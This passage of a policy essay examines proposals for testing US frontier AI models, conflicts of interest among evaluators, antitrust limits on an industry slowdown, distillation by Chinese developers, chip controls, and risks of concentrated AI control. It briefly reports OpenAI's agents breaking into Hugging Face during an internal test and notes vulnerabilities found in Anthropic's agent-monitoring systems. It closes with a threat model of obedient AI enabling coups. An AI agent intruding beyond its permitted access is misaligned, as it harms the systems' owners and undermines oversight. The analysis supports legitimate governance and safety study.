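The simplest design is to have a government agency test the models. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have formally established CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, within the Commerce Department. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the Commerce Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director and that its standards would have been voluntary. According to the opinion newsletter amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer is pressing for compulsory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks private audits are not enough.

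A government agency doesn't need the companies' money, and it can use classified knowledge about weapons that private testers lack. But it answers to politicians, and an administration that labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" could also use it to punish a company it disliked or spare one it favoured. Officials have already intervened without a settled procedure, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

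The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead create a market of private testers called independent verification organisations. The Commerce Department would license them, and each developer in the bill's top tier would choose one and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the department on whether the company's precautions were adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this design because it draws on the industry's specialists, while the government sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when danger is imminent.

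A verifier could not block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order. For less urgent problems, it could only recommend changes. The company would have to respond in writing, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice. Later regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let the government push companies to fix such problems earlier.

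The bill gives the Secretary a lot of power. The Secretary would appoint the under secretary who licenses the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the bill for basing the under secretary's office on a single line in the definitions. The Secretary would also issue the emergency orders and decide the first appeal against them. While an order was provisional, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. After that, a company could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but would have to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful.

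Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a third design in July 2026, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and fund it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

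Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests that industry should provide most of the money for an AI testing body, and that its board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could also cover open and foreign models, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

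The body would also choose and regularly update the benchmarks that define a frontier model, so it would decide which models have to be tested as well as which ones pass. Hassabis expects it to design its first tests in consultation with the frontier companies and later to write its own, which it would keep secret so that developers couldn't train for them. He doesn't explain who would appoint the board or hear appeals.

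FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can leave it short of money. A similar body for AI might get most of its budget from five or six companies, and could hardly ignore it if two of them threatened to withhold payment. Congress could prevent this by making the fees compulsory and setting them by law.

The proposal quickly won endorsements from Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the heads of Block and Box, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*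 (2026).

The fourth design puts outside evaluators inside the companies permanently. Amodei called for this in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A check just before release would have come too late for that attack, because the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Embedded evaluators could watch how a company uses its own models. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have to consider internal use too, whereas Hassabis's proposal focuses on models that are about to go on sale.

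| | Government agency | Licensed verifiers | Hassabis's body | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | taxpayers, unless Congress sets fees | presumably the developer that hires the verifier | mostly the industry | the company or outside donors |
| Who appoints | the Commerce Secretary, in the June draft | the developer, from a list that Commerce licenses | not settled | the company, unless a law says otherwise |
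| Who can refuse a release | the agency, if Congress gives it that power | the Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | the body, once passing is compulsory | only the company |
| Who hears appeals | normally the agency, then a court | the Secretary, then a federal court | not settled; at FINRA, the SEC and then a court | nobody, as there is no binding decision |

### The tester's incentives

A verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings on the securities they were selling and could take their business to a more lenient agency. The FRONTIER Act forbids companies from tying an auditor's pay to the result of the yearly audit. It has no such clause for verifiers, and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations that the Commerce Department would write later.

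The bill does give verifiers one strong reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction. This threat matters more because victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct. But a verifier could also protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, and a report with 200 warnings would give the government little idea which to act on.

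### Whether queues would protect the largest companies

amuse on X compares AI testing to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and a rejected engineer never learns why. In such a city the shortage of inspectors does much of what a ban would do. Large companies can keep a scarce tester on retainer and live with the delay, while a small developer may run out of money.

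If approved testers can complete 12 reviews a year and developers submit 18 models, six models will still be waiting at the end of the year, and the last of them will wait about six more months. An established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a startup that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell will spend $120 million before its first sale.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, and it evaluates models for several frontier companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes writes that METR, her organisation, has to compete with frontier companies for the people it needs, and that the difficulty of hiring them is the main limit on its work.

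But the queue in the example would form only if a model had to pass testing before release. That could happen under Hassabis's plan or an agency with a similar power. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release its model while the verifier was still working. Only companies in the bill's top tier would need a verifier, so the startup in the example would be exempt, as amuse on X acknowledges.

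The bill could still hurt the smallest companies in the top tier. They could be required to hire a verifier a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client, even if that verifier could take only one. A company that couldn't find a verifier in time would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Over a year, that could take more than a fifth of the revenue of a company just above the tier's threshold of $5 billion over three years, but only about 0.6% of Anthropic's, at its August pace. A court would probably be more lenient with a company that had tried to comply. Congress could remove the risk by delaying the requirement until there were enough verifiers for every company that needed one.

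Companies in the tier below would need only a yearly audit, but the auditor would have to use experts in frontier-model safety. A challenger that had spent $1 billion on AI would therefore compete with Google for some of the same specialists.

amuse on X also complains that the bill's yearly government report on the verifier market would come too late. In fact the first report is due within a year of the law's enactment, before any company would have to hire a verifier, though by then there might be hardly any market to study. The newsletter's other suggestions would help under any of the four designs. Testers could publish their waiting times and give written reasons for a rejection, and developers could take valid results with them when they change testers.

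A deadline would also help. If the tester did not decide within 30 days, the model could go on sale, so a queue could not keep a challenger out of the market. However, an overworked tester would then let dangerous models through by default, and the release of an open-weight model could not be undone. Paying for more testers, or reviewing the most dangerous models first, would avoid this problem but cost more.

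### The evaluators' ties to Anthropic

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to him and his company, Anthropic. It reports that the charity funder Open Philanthropy pays part of the evaluator METR's costs. It adds that Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

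*Holden Karnofsky*, an old METR biography, confirms the personal connection. It lists him as an unpaid adviser and discloses his marriage and a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. METR wrote it while he was still at Open Philanthropy, so it isn't evidence that he advises METR today.

The claim about money is harder to confirm. METR says it is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It names more than a dozen donors, and Open Philanthropy is not among them, but the list ends with "many others". Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so even if it did contribute, its grant would be different from a payment by Anthropic.

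METR now also refuses any donation that employees of frontier companies make or direct. In an earlier fundraising post, Barnes had written that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, and that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

It still accepts free use of the companies' models, and it can't study their internal systems without permission. This dependence may matter more than the family connection, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to take part next time. A legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would remove that threat.

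METR's published work gives some evidence that it doesn't protect Anthropic. A staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October 2026 METR reported similar problems at OpenAI, after a three-week exercise with another research group. But outsiders can't see what METR left out, which anyone who suspects bias would want to know. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that these companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so.

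The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, it is a much more direct conflict of interest than anything known about METR, because Accenture would earn about $200 million a year from the company it evaluates. Accenture's total revenue is around $70 billion a year, so it could afford to lose the contract, but the managers in charge of the contract might still be unwilling to lose it.

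### Proposals to slow the frontier

Testing each model separately doesn't stop companies from racing to build the next one. Some people in the industry wanted to slow that race before Amodei took up the idea, and an employees' letter of July 2026 was titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. The ANI news report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists the essay's three steps: embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

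Amodei thinks regulation of all American frontier companies would work best, because it would also bind those that refuse to cooperate. He wants the rules to keep the models' abilities in balance with safety. He also asked for a "narrow waiver" from competition law for certain conversations about safety, according to The American Conservative. Hassabis had already written in July that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier companies if necessary.

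On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Each company could adopt these measures without discussing its plans with the others, so the measures raise far fewer competition problems than an agreement about speed would.

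### Why competition law treats a slowdown with suspicion

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to fix prices are the best-known example, but an agreement to delay better products can hurt customers just as much. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for jointly holding back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled and promised not to do so again.

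An agreement between companies not to compete can violate antitrust law even if it is meant to protect the public. A professional society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for public safety. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would face the same objection, which is why Amodei wants an antitrust waiver.

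Without one, each company can still slow down on its own, publish what it learns about dangerous behaviour and lobby, even jointly with competitors, for a law that slows everyone. The legal risk begins when companies promise each other to hold back. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't, so voluntary restraint is likely to be brief.

### The cartel charge

The American Conservative argues that the companies would gain from a slowdown whatever its effect on safety. Frontier companies spend enormous sums because each fears that the others will overtake it. If they all slowed down together, they could cut that spending without losing their positions. The magazine points out that OpenAI is still losing money and that Elon Musk, whose AI company also loses money, also supports a slowdown.

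If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion compute budget for 2026 went to research and training, cutting that spending by a fifth would save $5 billion a year.

The magazine also compares the proposal with attempts to organise American railways. Railway companies that had agreed on high prices kept undercutting each other with secret rebates, and published rates made this cheating easier to detect. Embedded evaluators could similarly detect cheating on a slowdown by checking whether any company was secretly training a bigger model. But any safety agreement needs such checks too, so having inspectors doesn't make a pact a cartel. The information they share matters more, because launch dates and computing budgets would greatly help competitors fix prices, while reports of dangerous incidents would be of little use for that.

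The best reply to the charge of acting as a cartel is that a slowdown that binds only the leading companies gives others a chance to catch up, whereas a cartel needs to keep outsiders from taking its customers. Amodei's August defence of regulation, which The Tribune also reported, relied on the same argument.

Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind, and the leaders agree to develop at half their normal speed while others continue as before. The lag shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. The leaders would save money on training but lose the advantage that lets them charge a premium, so a company that cared only about profit would have reason to hesitate before signing.

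The example also shows a limit to the reply. Once the followers reach the frontier, a rule that covers every frontier model will bind them too. Unless they stay outside the agreement, they can catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. Even so, customers would have more suppliers than before.

The reply fails if the slowdown binds the followers from the start. If every developer has to halve its speed, a model six months of normal progress behind the leaders stays that far behind, and it takes a year to reach their present level instead of six months. An agreement with China could have this effect. The American Conservative argues that international coordination would restrain the makers of Kimi K3, GLM and DeepSeek, which are among the most serious competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. A fixed danger threshold could have the same effect on any challenger above it. Supporters of such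 a slowdown have to defend it on safety grounds and can't also promise that it will help competition.

The reply is also weaker if the leaders agree only to delay releases, because challengers can't copy or distil an unreleased model, and its owner can keep improving it in private. A slowdown that helps challengers would therefore have to limit training and internal use, which are harder for outsiders to check than a release date.

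Lawmakers could use these differences to decide what a waiver should allow. Companies can discuss a newly discovered danger without sharing information about prices or customers. An agreement to limit training needs more justification, and the strongest safeguard would be for a public body to set the limit, publish its reasons and end the limit on a fixed date unless new evidence supports renewal. The companies would then be following a rule that outsiders could challenge in court. This would reduce the risk of a cartel, but regulatory capture would still be possible because the companies might have influenced the body that wrote the rule.

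### Antitrust protection in return for open models

Frontier companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust liability so that they can cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any company using the safe harbour be required to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies that didn't want the protection would have no such obligation.

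The release would give customers something in return for weaker competition among the leading companies, because competition between hosts would keep the published model's price low. If the companies used their meetings to raise prices, customers could switch to models that those same companies had released.

The timing is difficult because open-weight models are only about four to six months behind. If an American company published each model a year after its first release, better free models would usually be available already, and few people would switch. If it published after three months, customers would have a good reason to wait instead of paying for the closed version. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the released models have to beat Chinese ones without exposing the companies' most valuable methods or creating serious danger, and thinks few models may meet all these conditions.

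If a general slowdown halved the speed of the whole frontier, a six-month-old model would be only three months of normal progress behind. The public would get a better free model on the same schedule, but the company would give up more of its advantage and the evaluators would have less room for error.

The proposal also depends on what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If the company keeps its antitrust protection, it has a reason to hope for failure, because it would get the benefit without giving anything away. If it loses the protection, it has a reason to press the evaluator to pass a dangerous model. A better rule would require the company to publish a safer substitute within a few months, such as a smaller model or one trained without the hazardous material. An evaluator that the company neither chose nor paid could best judge whether the substitute was good enough.

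The arrangement might hurt smaller American developers of open-weight models, which would have to compete with free models from companies that could recover the training costs from their closed products. Users would gain cheap models in the short term. But if the smaller developers quit, the supply of American open models would depend on the same few frontier companies, which could end it by giving up the safe harbour.

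## Chip controls, distillation rules and Chinese open models

Chinese developers make most of the open-weight models that Americans use, so the US government can decide which open models are available without passing a law on openness. A trade blacklist or a purchasing rule can push a model off American servers, and a limit on chip sales can keep a developer from training the next one. Officials can do much of this under existing powers, while safety bills still need Congress to act.

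Much of the case for acting rests on the charge that Chinese developers copied American models through distillation.

### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to get better at repairing software, and can send requests to a stronger model, the teacher. It collects thousands of programming problems, sends them to the teacher and records the answers, along with any working the teacher shows. It discards answers that fail a check, for instance because the repaired program doesn't run. Then it trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. For a problem x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training reduces this sum:

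loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token adds 4.6 to the loss if the student gave it a 1% chance, but only 0.1 if the student gave it a 90% chance. Developers use the same formula when they train on ordinary text, and distillation differs only in that the teacher wrote the text.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) popularised distillation. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a student model on the teacher model's probabilities for every possible answer, which carry more information than a single answer. Developers of closed models mostly sell only the text their models produce. A developer can also have the student write its own answers and pay to have the teacher grade them.

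Distillation is cheap because the teacher model's developer has already paid for the failed experiments. The student model must still handle general language well before distillation, so its developer can't skip pretraining, the most expensive stage of training.

### Ordinary use, broken contracts and false accounts

Developers routinely use one model's outputs to train or test another, often with permission. DeepSeek's R1 licence expressly allows it. Signatories of the July industry letter defended the technique as widely used and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful extraction, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

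A customer who pays under its own name can still break its contract by using a model's outputs to build a competing model, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid. The provider can close the account or sue. Copyright law is little help, since American law doesn't protect text that has no human author.

American officials and companies allege that operators open thousands of accounts under false names and send requests through proxies, servers that hide where a request comes from. This lets them avoid usage limits and restrictions on Chinese customers. Someone who sees nothing wrong with training on a model's outputs can still object to the fraud.

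When two House committees opened an investigation into Chinese models in April 2026, they accepted that distillation can be legitimate. But their serious concerns included fraudulent accounts, proxy networks and violations of American companies' terms of service, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. If Congress made all of these violations unlawful, OpenAI and Anthropic could change what counted as unlawful training by editing their terms.

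### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*. It said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based this on IP addresses, data about the requests and information from other companies, but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

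The same month, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. Google and xAI have also reported distillation that broke their terms, according to *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute. In 2025, the House Select Committee on China had already judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation.

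The White House alleged industrial-scale campaigns in April, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. On 22 July, between K3's launch and the release of its weights, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot may have run a covert platform for distilling American models and trained on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. By November the two House committees were referring to "stolen intelligence" without qualification, though they were writing about China in general. The classified annex to their report could contain stronger evidence than the public has seen.

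DeepSeek has answered part of the charge. Its researchers told reviewers of their R1 paper, published in Nature in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could contain AI-written text. A Chinese model that introduces itself as Claude is therefore weak evidence of distillation, as it could have picked up the phrase online. Moonshot doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Kratsios. In April, neither it nor DeepSeek, MiniMax or Alibaba immediately answered questions from Semafor (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

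The evidence that somebody extracted outputs on a large scale is stronger than the evidence of how much it helped. If each of Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens. Moonshot says it trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, about 900 times as many. A small amount of well-chosen data can teach a model a lot about planning or using tools, and the alleged platform might have collected much more data, but Moonshot would still have had to do most of the training itself.

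### What an anti-distillation law would stop

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build fully open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, argues that broad rules against distillation would hurt open research. For example, *Tülu 3* (2024), which he co-wrote, gives a complete recipe for turning an open base model into a capable assistant. The recipe used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write some of the training examples and to rate answers from other models. Few universities could pay people to do that much writing and grading.

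If the law required a closed developer's permission for such work, Lambert's team would have to ask a company that competes with open models. A developer in China could keep using false accounts, because an American court would struggle to punish it. The rule would therefore restrict American researchers more than the Chinese companies that prompted it.

A law against using false identities and evading access controls would not restrict ordinary research. It could apply to American resellers and proxy operators, and give officials firmer grounds for sanctions abroad. It would not address misuse of models already public. Closed developers would gain most, since their lead would last longer. The House committees want to "impose costs on illicit extraction", but Congress has not passed a law on distillation. Companies therefore rely on their contracts and on catching suspicious accounts.

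### What the House committees found

*Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment in its foreword. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

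Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that House lawmakers examined three companies, which they call "illustrative, not exhaustive". Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

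These cases only partly support the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others. Six months is significant, but removing Huawei's equipment took years. The committees also accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. In April the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had warned that Chinese AI companies could hand over data collected from Airbnb and Anysphere.

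Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Even the prospect of restrictions can change which models a company uses. Anysphere has a ready alternative because SpaceX, which bought it in August, makes its own Grok models, but startups without a parent company that trains models have fewer alternatives.

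The committees' claims about security are harder to assess. They warn that ordinary evaluations may miss dangerous behaviour in Chinese models. Uren replies that hidden risks are probably present in any AI system. The security company CrowdStrike did report in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet, though the company thought this was probably an unintended effect of training. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution with any developer's model.

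The committees also cite an unnamed American frontier developer, which found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. They conclude that people can no longer assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. But five months is only slightly less than six, and Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag was six to seven months.

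### A ban on business use

A general ban would stop law-abiding companies like Airbnb and DoorDash from using Chinese models, but it would do little about criminals. The committees say that in September and October an attacker breached several South Korean financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on American business use would not have prevented that. A ban on hosting could make the largest models harder for American criminals to rent, but those criminals could use a host abroad.

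Amodei made the same point about misuse in July, writing for Anthropic that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He conceded that a ban would also protect American AI companies from competition. His own company would benefit, along with OpenAI and Google, and so would Nvidia and other American developers of open-weight models, whose strongest free rivals would disappear.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models with the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice. The comparison may understate the effect on prices, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It wants Washington to gather more evidence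 on the models while acting directly against their developers. In a June report, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department assess each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

No general ban is in force, and the House committees did not propose one for ordinary businesses, but industry remains worried. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It argued that these models benefit companies across the economy, partly by lowering AI costs. Its own members also benefit from cheaper models because they build AI into the software they sell.

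### Limits on government purchasing

A Department of Homeland Security order, made public in October, already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The House committees recommend extending this to all Chinese-developed models and to work on federal contracts. They also recommend removing the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring agencies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

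Such rules could reach well beyond government offices. Federal agencies spend roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, and a contractor may find it simpler to drop Chinese models everywhere than to keep two sets of tools. The US government also classifies 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including finance, health care and food. If officials defined "sensitive functions" broadly, the rules could come close to a ban on business use.

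The definition of a Chinese model matters just as much, because a rule could cover or exempt a model like Anysphere's Composer 2, which has a Chinese base but got most of its training from an American company. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list for buyers the models inside a product. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much Chinese training brings a model under the rule.

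Purchasing limits can protect sensitive systems from hidden flaws while leaving other businesses free to choose their models, but they don't reduce criminal misuse. American companies that sell to the government would gain, including developers of both open-weight and closed models.

### Sanctions on developers

Zhipu is on the US Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to a company but doesn't by itself forbid downloading models the company publishes. Hugging Face's staff could therefore use Zhipu's GLM-5.2 against the July break-in.

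Financial sanctions that barred all dealings with a developer would go further. They would be especially effective against K3, because its licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot. If the US government prohibited such agreements, the big American clouds could not lawfully host the model, even without a rule against open weights. Most customers can't run K3 on their own machines, so they would lose access to it. Airbnb and DoorDash don't pay any Chinese developer, so they would have no contract to cancel.

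Sanctions might not stop free downloads. The main American sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked a ban on TikTok in 2020. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. Even if sanctions did stop downloads, criminals would keep the copies they had. Sanctions would benefit developers of competing models, closed or open, and also small hosts below Moonshot's revenue limit if those hosts could lawfully continue. No public sanctions on Moonshot appear to have followed the July debate.

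### Chip controls

Chip controls affect Chinese developers before they have a model to publish. The United States first restricted sales of the most powerful training chips and of chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The House Select Committee on China argues that China still can't make frontier chips in the numbers or quality it needs, and that the United States and its allies control the equipment that would let it do so. But the committee also found, in its April 2026 report *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, that China buys large volumes of advanced chips legally and smuggles others.

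The policy has changed direction several times. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, Lau and colleagues report. If each had matched an H100, together they would have provided about half the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. None had shipped by then. Some shipped in July with a 25% surcharge, but a Commerce official called the quantity trivial, according to Hindustan Times. Nvidia has since halted these sales, and its newer Blackwell chips remain blocked.

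On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it blacklisted seven companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply such chips to China. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most powerful chips or renting time on them abroad. Congress had not agreed on the final text by early December.

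The controls restrict both open and closed Chinese developers, but may have encouraged open releases. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe how open-weight models became central to China's AI industry after the 2022 controls. A developer that is short of chips can't serve millions of foreign customers itself, but it can publish its weights and let customers supply the hardware. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes China's support for open weights as a hedge against American chip bans. Tighter controls could therefore slow the training of new Chinese models while giving developers more reason to publish the ones they finish.

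Chip controls also give Chinese developers a reason to buy domestic chips. Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If that is true, the controls did not prevent a model only months behind the frontier, though Zhipu might have built a better one with Nvidia chips.

Slower Chinese progress would indirectly reduce misuse by delaying dangerous open models from China, but it would not stop an American or European developer from publishing one. Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, give Anthropic and OpenAI a longer lead and less competition for scarce chips, and bring Huawei more customers in China.

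Amodei wants the American lead to be as large as possible, so that democracies have room to slow down. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, criticises the lack of a stopping point. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without one, supporters can always justify another round of controls, whatever the last one achieved.

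### Building an American alternative

The House committees concede that restrictions leave a gap, because American developers don't offer an open-weight model with the price and performance that businesses want. Their proposed national initiative would offer developers public computing resources, a guaranteed federal customer, shared testing and "lawful access to American frontier models for training". That access would allow American open-weight developers to distil frontier models legally, which Chinese developers allegedly do by fraud.

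The frontier companies would have to cooperate. If they could refuse or set any price, little might change. If Congress compelled them, they would demand compensation for helping competitors. Uren, who likes the idea, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby fiercely.

The computing would cost little by frontier standards. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that Lambert started, calls for several developers with at least 10,000 leading-edge chips each. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, 10,000 chips would cost each developer $400 million before power and staff. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, a developer with that many would have less than 2% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That might be enough to stay within a few months of the frontier, especially with authorised distillation, but hardly enough to lead.

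A domestic supply would also protect American users from decisions in Beijing. China's Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, possibly including a ban on releasing them publicly, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS.

An American open-weight model would be as easy to misuse as a Chinese one of equal ability. But a government that pays for a model can attach conditions. It could require developers to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, or require the model to pass a test after experts have tried to remove its safeguards. It has no such leverage over Moonshot. The initiative would benefit smaller open-weight developers, the businesses that use their models, and Nvidia, which would sell many of the chips. Congress has not funded it. The two committee chairmen who proposed it are Republicans and will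 lose their chairmanships when Democrats take over the House in January, so it will need new sponsors.

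## What concentrated or dispersed control could lead to

Many more people would have their own copy of a strong AI model if Congress paid for American open-weight ones, as the House committees propose, and fewer might if it gave the government power to block releases, as senators have discussed. At worst, a few people who controlled the best AI could use it to take over a government permanently, or, if anyone could have it, a single person could cause a disaster that nobody else could prevent. Neither has happened, so the evidence is arguments about how they could happen and some smaller events that resemble parts of them.

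### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of the danger from concentrated control in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought. They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to carry out policies, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

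Davidson and his co-authors think future AI that outperforms the best human experts could remove this protection. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey one person. Because armies and ministries have ordinary reasons to automate, such as cost and speed, much of the change could happen legally, gradually and before anyone planned a coup. The danger depends on whom the systems obey. Military AI that refused illegal orders would preserve some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide now.

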